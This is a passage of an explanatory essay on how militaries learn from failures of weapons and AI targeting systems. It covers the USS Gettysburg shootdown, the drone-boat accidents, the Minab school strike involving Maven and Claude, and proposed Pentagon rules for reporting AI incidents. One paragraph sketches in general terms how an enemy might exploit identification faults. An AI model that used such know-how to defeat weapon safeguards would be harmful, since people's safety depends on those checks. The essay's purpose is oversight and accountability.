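The 152-page investigation attributes the shootdown to several kinds of failure, of which the equipment failures are the best documented. In the weeks beforehand, the *Gettysburg* had repeatedly lost Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, and it was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had worse problems. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members describing out-of-date IFF displays and missing replies in Mode 5, a newer form of encrypted IFF.

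The Tornado's broken transponder endangered one aircraft, but when a ship's own IFF fails, every friendly aircraft nearby can lose its protection at once. In the earlier example, if none of the 41,000 flights could be identified, the number that looked like missiles would rise from four to about 410.

Training was the second problem. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). An official from the group told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The *Gettysburg* also took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets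 would leave or how they would return.

The evidence about fatigue is weaker. Investigators thought that physical and psychological factors might have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening, and Business Insider lists tiredness as a possible factor. The crew had been fighting off drones at night and was presumably tired, but it is hard to say how much difference that made.

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They thought he had lost track of the situation and that his team had failed to help him recover. The Navy expects "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates should challenge a superior who is making a mistake, and several people had enough information and time to do so. Rochlin and colleagues had admired this habit on carrier flight decks in the 1980s, but it was evidently missing from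 the cruiser's combat information centre that night.

The investigation also accepts that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges's control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk, an admission senior officers rarely make in reports they sign.

### What happened to the fault reports

Many people knew about these faults before the shootdown. Business Insider reports that, early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the *Gettysburg* exchange tracks and identities with other units. The IFF had also broken down repeatedly, and according to Air Force Times the strike group had done essentially nothing about it. TWZ reports that information about the failures did not go properly up the chain of command. Both accounts could be true if commanders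 failed to act on some reports and never received others. News accounts do not establish how far each report got.

Knowledge of the fault was also not passed between shifts in the same room. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on shift did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. A jet that gave no friendly reply looked suspicious to them. If someone had told them at the handover that the equipment was unreliable, they would have had good reason to question that suspicion. Classification rules did not prevent such a warning, since everyone in the room had clearance.

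After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and was partly due to software. Faults had been appearing on screens for weeks before the jet was lost. More than 30 Navy warships had been in the Red Sea fighting, so someone comparing their reports might have recognized the shared fault earlier. Navy officials said they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, the cruiser's type of combat system, and started 15 training initiatives.

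### A near miss that leaked

On the first day, Central Command announced that the *Gettysburg* had mistakenly hit an F/A-18 (Fortune, 2024), but it did not mention the missile that had nearly hit another. The public learned of the second jet from a source who spoke to Fox News, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. Disclosing the second shot would hardly have helped an enemy defeat the ship, though a first announcement can be incomplete for innocent reasons.

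Aircrew accounts of the incident then appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no accountability and nothing being done to prevent a repeat. In January 2025, however, the Navy's second-ranking officer, Admiral Jim Kilby, promised to learn from the incident, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and the head of naval aviation said officials had already held "a big debrief". The people most likely to be shot at evidently did not know of a result. Reynard had warned that people stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it, and in this case they told the public instead.

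The Navy released its investigation of the *Gettysburg* incident on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the event, together with three others on mishaps in the *Truman*'s carrier strike group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the *Gettysburg* report as the most heavily redacted of the four. The Navy's announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), called the second shot a "near miss".

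The discipline is still largely secret. Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025 after about two years in command, in what the Navy presented as a routine ceremony. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word "relieved", but navies use that word for any captain who hands over command. By contrast, the Navy openly removed the *Truman*'s captain after a collision that February. Hodges's name does not appear in the released Gettysburg report. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

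The argument for keeping punishments private, that public shaming discourages candour, is much weaker for a captain or an admiral than for a junior operator. The aircrew had complained specifically about accountability, and a punishment could not reassure them if they never heard of it.

### What an enemy could learn

The military's best argument for keeping these reports secret is that they describe how to fool a weapon. An enemy who knew exactly which speeds and angles make Patriot classify something as an anti-radiation missile could design an attack that stayed just outside those limits, or build cheap decoys that fell within them and drew expensive interceptors. If the enemy knew that a cruiser's IFF display lagged, it could send a drone in behind returning jets, when the crew would be least sure what they were looking at.

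Disclosing a fault is most dangerous while it is widespread and unrepaired. The Navy faced that situation after December 2024, when other ships in range of Houthi missiles had the same identification friend or foe (IFF) problem. A year later, officials said repairs were still under way. Withholding the technical detail was therefore reasonable, and some of the delay in disclosure may have been too.

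But the more widespread a fault is, the more crews need to know about it. The Navy could have kept the information from the Houthis while sharing it with American sailors and pilots. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units, and a classified version could have reached them long before the public one. Allies need warnings too, as the Tornado's British crew did, but sharing a secret with them makes it more likely to leak. A service can often tell allies what precaution to take without explaining why. Under the Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors, pilots would have known where to fly without learning how Patriot classified a descending jet. An enemy who learned a corridor's location could use it too, so planners would have to keep changing it.

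Much of what readers need would not help an enemy. The British disclosed that Patriot's criteria were too broad without publishing the criteria, and American officials told reporters that IFF software was faulty across the fleet without explaining how to trigger the fault. If those statements were safe to make while the weapons were in service, it is difficult to see how an enemy could exploit the names of the officers the Navy disciplined. Officials who redact a report could mark which deletions protect a weapon and which protect a person. Any scheme for reporting failures of military AI would also need that distinction.

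### Whether the lessons of 2003 reached the cruiser

The Defense Science Board had named Aegis among the systems that failed to share a common picture in 2003, so its findings concerned the Navy as well as the Army. The table compares the weaknesses investigators found in the two cases.

| Iraq, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exercises had shown that IFF was unreliable, without a proper fix | IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, without a proper fix |
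| The Tornado's crew did not know their transponder was faulty | The new shift did not know the ship's IFF was faulty |
| The battery had poor links to other units | The cruiser kept losing its data link and had missed the planning |
| Crews learned to trust the system | The crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology |
| Routes home ignored where the Patriots were | The crew did not understand how the jets would return |

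The resemblance is striking, but the crew may still have been taught about 2003. The incidents involved different services and weapons, and people who know a lesson can still miss its relevance at the end of a long night. More than 30 warships took part in the Red Sea fighting, and the *Gettysburg*'s was the most serious case of friendly fire. Some of the other crews may have avoided the same mistake because they had learned from earlier ones. The public record does not show what Hodges's team had studied.

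There is better evidence about the Army. Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But training was not much longer, operators still moved on before they became expert, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from the script. If the Army had not fully learned the lesson fourteen years after shooting down the two aircraft, there is little reason to assume that another service had.

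The Board's remedy from 2003, giving operators more control over Patriot, would not have been enough on the *Gettysburg*. It was a sensible response to a launcher firing when its commander meant only to get it ready, but on the *Gettysburg* a person did decide to fire, relying on a display that had mislabelled the jets and a team that had misunderstood the plan. Giving a person the final decision helps only if that person has an independent way to find out that the machine is wrong. The British had recommended one such check in 2004, an IFF test between each aircraft and a controlling unit after take-off. If the *Gettysburg*'s crew had tested the ship's own equipment against each departing jet, they might have discovered the fault before the jets returned.

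The Navy also had warnings from other warships. In 1988 another Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024) groups that case with the Patriot shootdowns as evidence of flaws in how the military buys and develops software. In February 2024, ten months before the *Gettysburg* fired, a German warship in the same campaign mistakenly targeted an American drone. Its missiles missed because of a technical malfunction, according to Business Insider. That near miss was public, and it happened in the waters where the *Truman*'s group would later fight.

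## Drone-boat tests and AI-assisted targeting in 2025 and 2026

The people who write newer military software often work for private companies, and when it fails they may learn of the failure from a newspaper or not at all. The crew of the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, knew within minutes that they had fired at friendly jets. Press reports in 2025 revealed two accidents in the US Navy's drone-boat tests. In 2026 American missiles killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school, during a campaign where commanders used AI to choose targets faster.

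### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, during a Navy test of uncrewed boats off the California coast, a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water. The Navy urgently asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol to help with the rescue, and ended the test early. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident the following week, citing several unnamed sources.

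The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat was BlackSea's and the other was from its rival Saronic. David Jeans of Reuters reported the collision in August, citing videos and about a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and then appeared to continue on its course.

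One of Jeans's sources blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software meant to steer them. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused its contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

Nobody died in either accident, and anyone who could find out what had happened could learn from them. An engineer at another boat builder could learn from the press that a towed boat had accelerated, but not which command had caused it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, bases its entry on the capsizing on a single news report. Commercial competition may be a bigger obstacle here than military secrecy, since BlackSea and Saronic compete for the same customer and neither has much reason to explain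 its failures to the other. Only the Navy could require both companies to do so.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead.

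The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school also had its own website.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, picks out objects of interest and helps officers choose targets and weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the system's appeal by noting that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from one company's satellites. Analysts are still supposed to check how the software labels objects.

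Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was used alongside Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers and did not directly create targets. It suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

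### Was AI to blame?

Nobody has established what part, if any, AI played in the strike. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the explanations come from unnamed officials speaking to reporters, and some of those officials may be protecting themselves or their colleagues.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that old targeting data might be the reason. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a longer investigation that Bloomberg published in September. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, although a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main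 intelligence database. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note and found that a further check on targets had been optional.

The analyst recorded the hazard seven years before it killed anyone, which is the kind of report safety officers hope for. The note was in the wrong system, and these accounts do not describe a secrecy rule that kept it from the people choosing targets. Those people could also have found the school on the internet.

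Another explanation is that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", as three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

Bloomberg's sources also cited over-reliance on AI. Maven let staff prepare in minutes a list of proposed targets that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, and it did not. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that officers had already received warnings that their intelligence was old, since those officers had less reason to rely on Maven to flag the problem. Both accounts could still be true if the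 warnings were general and people had learned to click past them, or if the people who received the warnings were not the ones relying on Maven. A record of what each officer saw on screen would probably settle the matter.

Other officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike and ordinary human error a likely one. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

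Part of this disagreement is about what it means to blame AI. People had put the site in the database long before the war. The complaint about Maven is that officers trusted it to catch this old mistake, or that it let them work too fast to catch the mistake themselves. None of these officials is reported to have said that a program mistook a picture of a school for a naval base. A headline such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. Stale data can also lead to deadly strikes without any AI, as it did when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

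Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI made an isolated mistake is too narrow a question, because AI can also amplify existing failings. Speed is the obvious way it could do so. In an interview replayed by Democracy Now!, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week per person, that is at least 52 hours of work per target in 2003 and less than two and a half minutes now. Sankar was praising the product and his figures are rough, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, one person would have had less than 25 minutes for each target.

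After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check could have existed earlier if the military had asked for one. It is not an admission of fault, since a company may improve a product that already met the contract's requirements.

### The unpublished investigation

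According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran had done it. According to Airwars, as of June the government had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

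The formal investigation into the Iran school strike began in March. NPR reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

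By autumn the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's review of the campaign, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

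The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to withhold part of the report, because the fighting continues and Iran could learn from it how American officers choose targets. The election has no bearing on that risk, so if Bloomberg's sources are right, somebody chose that date for another reason. The delay matters less for learning if the Pentagon has already sent a classified version to every unit that prepares targets, but it has not said whether it did.

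### What a supplier can find out

A software company normally learns about faults from its customers, through usage records, complaints and requests for help. This mostly stops on a classified network, where a copy of the model runs on computers cut off from the internet. The officers' questions, the model's answers and the results of any strike stay there. The company can correct an error only if the customer describes it or lets company employees with security clearances examine it.

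In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. He added that a human makes the final decision. To check whether Claude had, for example, summarized an old intelligence file without mentioning its age, an engineer at Anthropic would need the file, the officer's question and Claude's answer, and would have to know which of more than 1,000 targets to ask about. All of that is presumably classified.

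Anthropic was also further from the users than Palantir, because Claude ran inside Palantir's product. Palantir evidently learned enough about the strike, from its customer or the newspapers, to add a check to Maven. A flaw in the underlying model could be harder for Palantir to fix, and Anthropic might never hear of it.

Like most details of Maven, the terms on which the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic share such information do not appear to be public. Lawfare notes that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had no right to hear about failures or had one and did not use it. This matters when judging Amodei's answer, because a chief executive who cannot find out is in a different position from one who would rather not ask. Peurifoy valued the Fowler letter because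 it stopped officials from using the excuse that they had not asked.

The military has good reasons to limit what a supplier sees, because anyone who could read every question to a targeting system would know what the United States was planning to bomb. Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were also poor. In February the Pentagon had announced that it would phase Claude out, after Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to MyJoyOnline. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to volunteer an account of its own mistakes to Anthropic. If it replaces Claude without recording where the model failed, the developers of the next model will have to discover any similar weakness themselves.

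A commercial AI company is in a weaker position to hear about minor faults than Sandia's engineers, who had trouble hearing about them even with clearances and a permanent role in looking after the bombs.

### The civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon had also built a programme to learn from bad strikes by investigating civilian harm and working to prevent it, with a centre where experienced targeters and investigators worked together. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* puts the programme's staff at about 200. Wes Bryant, a senior adviser there, told ProPublica that the military had finally been getting serious about reform. Cuts forced Bryant out in the spring of 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" the priority.

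Bloomberg reported that the cuts removed about 90% of the staff, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though Newswav mentions the command later refilled a few posts. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A full team might also have missed the school, because ten people dividing the first day's targets would each have had more than 100. But they would have known to look closely at buildings beside a base, and they could have started before the war. They would also have been available to review the strikes afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that does not assess its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether the tools are helping.

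The older reviews also had serious weaknesses. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR looked into the case.

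Maven's role in that attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Until then, outsiders who examined the case had no reason to ask whether software had influenced the commander. According to Airwars, the United States did not publicly link Maven to any particular strikes until February 2024, and the number of earlier strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains secret. Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The analysis cannot show that Maven increased harm either, because nobody outside the military can tell which strikes used it.

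In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause or commission an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Air Force Special Operations Command grounded its Ospreys in 2022 after two clutch failures that killed nobody. The Pentagon, by contrast, made Maven a permanent programme in March, within weeks of the Minab strike.

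### Near misses in a targeting system

A pilot usually knows about a near collision, but an officer who nearly bombs a school may never find out, because a wrong target looks the same as a right one until somebody checks. The table lists four kinds of event that could count as near misses for a system that recommends targets.

| Event | Who could notice |
|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects a civilian building that the system recommended | The reviewer, who may just move on to the next target |
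| Bad weather cancels a strike on a building that is really a school | Nobody, unless someone reviews the file again |
| Missiles destroy a wrongly listed building while it is empty | Local people, or an assessor who asks what the building was |
| The system relies on a file that is years old, but the target is still military | Someone who compares the file's date with recent images |

Minab could easily have been the third kind. The school was sending its pupils home when the missiles hit, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. If the missiles had hit at night, an assessor looking at the rubble might have recorded a successful strike on part of a naval base. The old entry would have looked reliable, and officers would have had no reason to question others like it.

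The system cannot be relied on to identify its own near misses, because it will not flag a wrong answer that it gives with high confidence. Air Force Times mentions an Air Force tool that was "confidently wrong" and a 2024 report in which Maven recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Both systems may have improved greatly since then.

Rejected recommendations are the easiest near misses to collect, because the software could prompt each reviewer for a reason and store the answer, but they are also easy to misread. Suppose a system recommends 13,500 targets, roughly the number of American strikes in Iran by March, and one in 200, or about 68, is really a civilian site. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, they will log 61 near misses, and about seven civilian sites will be struck. If commanders then hurry the reviewers until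 they catch only half, they will log 34 near misses, and 34 civilian sites will be struck. Someone who read only the log would think the system had become much safer.

A separate team could avoid this error by rechecking a random sample of targets, including those that reviewers had approved. If one target in 200 were a mistake, a sample of 500 would have about a 92% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.995^500). The team would need time, recent images and permission to search the internet for the name of a school.

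## Proposals for reporting military AI incidents

In November 2023 the US Department of Defense disclosed that it was building an AI Incident Repository, where staff could look up past failures when developing new systems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, or could foreseeably have caused it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*, the repository was one of about 70 items in a new toolkit for responsible AI, but nobody in the department could use the repository yet. In the meantime, the toolkit linked to the public AI Incident Database, which gets its military cases mainly from the press, so Pentagon engineers might have to rely on news reports to learn from the Pentagon's own accidents.

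The department does not appear to have announced that the repository opened or said who may use it. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. Two proposals in Congress in 2026 would require the Pentagon to create a central system, and neither mentions the one from 2023. Even if an internal version exists, few people will send reports to a repository they have not heard of.

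### What the current directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive's definition of failure includes operator error, software faults, enemy jamming and situations nobody anticipated. It requires designers to make a weapon stop, or ask its operator for instructions, if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, and later changes require new tests.

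Most of these duties are meant to prevent failures, and the directive does not create a central office to collect reports of failures. If an autonomous weapon injures someone or does enough damage, the ordinary mishap rules require an investigation. But if it picks the wrong target and an operator stops it in time, each service decides how to record the event.

The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, such as drone boats without weapons, and software that only advises people, such as programs that recommend targets. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the policy to AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

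### What section 1501 would do

Congress passes a defence authorization act nearly every year to set military policy. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a reporting programme for the whole defence department, covering AI from development and testing through to operations.

The draft counts an event as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, performs much worse than it should in realistic conditions, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last category covers near misses. The Secretary of Defense would have to require prompt reports of all incidents. People would also have to report vulnerabilities, including any "systemic issue" that could create a safety risk, even if nothing had gone wrong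 yet.

The definition of an incident depends on how the AI system operates, which could leave a gap in reporting. If a targeting program correctly reads an old file and recommends a building that has since become a school, its users may think it worked properly. They ought to report the file as a vulnerability, but only if they consider the database part of the system.

Under the draft, the Secretary would have to "emphasize non-punitive reporting", and the department could not punish or retaliate against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". A commander could still use other evidence, apparently including evidence found because of the report. A pilot who writes to NASA has better protection than a soldier would have under this clause, because the FAA's immunity covers anything the agency learns from a report. The clause also restrains only the department,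 so a software engineer whose employer objected to a report would need to rely on other whistleblower laws.

The programme would also need a mechanism for "timely access to and sharing of relevant logs, system data, and model information". This could be the most useful clause, because an operator can describe what the software did but usually not why. But the draft does not require AI systems to keep logs, and it does not specify who must share them with whom.

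An official chosen by the Secretary would decide whether each report needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For a department-wide problem, the official would have to require a written plan and validation that any fixes in it were in place before the system could continue to be used. A rule like this could have helped with the Osprey, where nobody tracked whether the services had carried out earlier recommendations.

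The rule has a serious weakness, though, because it requires proof that a fix is in place but not that the fix works. In Iraq in 2003, commanders promptly put Patriot launchers on standby after the first friendly-fire shootdown, and that precaution contributed to the second. An official unwilling to withdraw a weapon during a war could also avoid the rule by rating the problem as one for a single programme.

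Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would send Congress's defence committees an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary. It would give the number of reports received, the main trends, including recurring risks, and the corrective actions. The list of recurring risks would be more useful than the counts, because members of Congress could ask why the same problem had appeared two years in a row. The draft does not require the department to publish the report, but withholding it would be harder to justify because it would be unclassified.

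### Where the bill stands

The programme seems to have stayed in the bill that the House passed on 22 July, though amendments may have changed its wording. It had become section 1502 by the time the committee reported the bill on 15 June, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House started from the committee's text and allowed votes on 320 amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). For the version that passed, GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists section 2224b of title 10 among the laws cited. This is good evidence that the programme was still in the bill, because the draft had given it that section number.

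The bill's troubles have had little to do with AI. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed it by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. House leaders also arranged to attach a contested bill on voter identification. A week earlier, a vote to bring up the Senate's own version had failed. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* attributes the failure to Democrats' objections to the war and to the growth in defence spending.

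The House and Senate were still trying to reconcile their versions in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). No final version appears to have become law by early December, which is late but not extraordinary. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, since fiscal 1977, defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began on 1 October.

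### An invented report from a classified programme

Suppose an operator in a classified programme supervises an armed drone whose software identifies boats and proposes targets. The software labels a fishing boat as a missile boat with high confidence. The operator notices nets on the deck and cancels the attack with four seconds to spare. Nobody outside the control room knows. To report the incident fully, the operator would have to admit approving the three previous targets without looking closely at the video.

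Section 1501 would require someone to report the fishing boat case. The report would go to an official chosen by the Secretary, but the draft does not require that official to be independent of commanders or of the people who buy AI. An obvious candidate is the department's chief digital and AI officer. Another section of the draft instructs that officer to speed up the deployment of AI models, which would give them a reason to treat awkward reports as local problems.

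The official's listed duties do not include discipline, but the draft doesn't require the official to remove the operator's name or keep it from the commander. The logs would also show how quickly the operator had approved the other three targets, which the commander could treat as separate evidence of neglect. An operator who realized this might report the software's mistake and omit the rest. Analysts would then not learn that the person meant to catch such mistakes had stopped checking, which is more worrying than the mistake itself.

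The Secretary has yet to write the procedures that would determine whether anyone outside the compartment heard of the case. The draft calls for protection of classified information but does not give the official's staff access to every compartment. The Secretary could set up a secure inbox for a few specially cleared analysts. The Secretary could also keep reports from the most secret programmes inside those programmes, which would protect the information but defeat much of the purpose of reporting.

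Keeping the report inside one programme could be especially harmful when the fault is in software. A bad batch of gears affects only the aircraft that received them, whereas all copies of an image-recognition model are likely to share the same weaknesses. If a second secret programme used the model on a different drone, its operators would need to know that the model could mistake fishing boats for missile boats. An alert could warn them without naming the first drone or its mission, but its writer would have to know that both programmes used the model.

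The draft does not require anyone to tell the model's maker either. The clause on sharing logs might allow it, but a contractor and a security officer could read that clause very differently. If the maker had supplied the model through another company, as Anthropic supplied Claude through Palantir, both companies might need to be involved. An analyst could sometimes make artificial pictures of fishing boats that caused the same error and send them those instead of real footage.

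Congress could fix much of this by choosing an official with no role in discipline or procurement, giving a small staff access to every compartment, and ensuring that when people report their own honest mistakes, the evidence their reports uncover can't be used against them. The staff would know the weaknesses of every American AI weapon, which would make their office an excellent target for spies. The office could reduce this danger by keeping only descriptions of failures and leaving mission details, locations and footage with the programmes.

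### What contractors object to

In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, Wiley Rein, which advises government contractors, called the definitions "incredibly broad" because they cover harms that the draft does not define. The firm also found it unclear who would have to report. It warned that the promise not to punish anyone based on a report alone might give companies less protection than they hoped for, and that some might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government.

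The complaint that the definition is too broad has some merit. If 100,000 people in the department used AI and each saw one reportable event a year, the official would receive slightly more reports than NASA's aviation system did in 2017. The official would also have to examine computer logs and check repairs, which NASA's staff did not have to do. But a narrower definition would probably exclude near misses first. It would be better to keep the definition broad and let people report minor events in a line or two.

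Contractors also have a reasonable concern about unfinished models. Developers expect a model to fail tests, and if every failure counted as an incident, a company might wait longer before letting military testers try it, so the testers would find its faults later. The department could exempt expected failures that endangered nobody, but it should not exempt testing altogether, because both of the 2025 drone-boat accidents happened in tests.

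The case for giving companies more protection is weaker. An operator who admits a mistake needs protection from a commander who has power over their career. A company that supplied bad software has lawyers, and its customer may be entitled to a refund. If filing a report protected a company from contract penalties, the company could file one whenever it expected trouble, as at least one airline told its pilots to do in the 1970s. Congress could protect a company's employees but not the company itself.

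A wider dispute over technical data could make it harder to get logs and model information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes sections of the House and Senate bills that would presume the government has broad rights to the technical data contractors deliver, and would require clear and convincing evidence from a contractor who wanted tighter restrictions. An incident investigator only needs to be able to read the records, which does not require the government to acquire the right to give the design to a competitor.

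### Senator Kelly's bill

In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly proposed another incident repository in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). It would cover autonomous weapons and the department's other AI capabilities, and follow aviation reporting systems as far as practical. The table compares it with the House committee's draft.

| | Section 1501, as drafted in May | Kelly's bill |
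|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Behaviour that could have caused significant harm | "Near-miss events", including wrong targets that nobody attacked |
| People who report | No punishment for the report alone | A way for operators to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal" |
| Evidence | Access to logs and model information | Systems must, where practicable, record target data and operators' actions |
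| Repairs | Validation of fixes for department-wide problems | Lessons shared across the department, with no required repair |
| Congress | An unclassified report every year | A classified briefing twice a year |

Kelly's definition fits targeting software better. It includes any case in which a system selects a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so it would clearly cover the case of the fishing boat that the operator spared. Kelly's bill would also require systems to keep the records that the House draft depends on but does not mandate.

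The House draft has stronger follow-up requirements, because it names an official responsible for acting on reports and requires some repairs. Kelly's bill protects operators who raise concerns about a system's reliability or controls, but this may not cover reports of their own mistakes. His bill would also keep its findings about incidents in classified briefings, so the public might never learn that a problem had recurred. The best law would combine the definition and record-keeping in Kelly's bill with the required repairs and unclassified report in the House draft.

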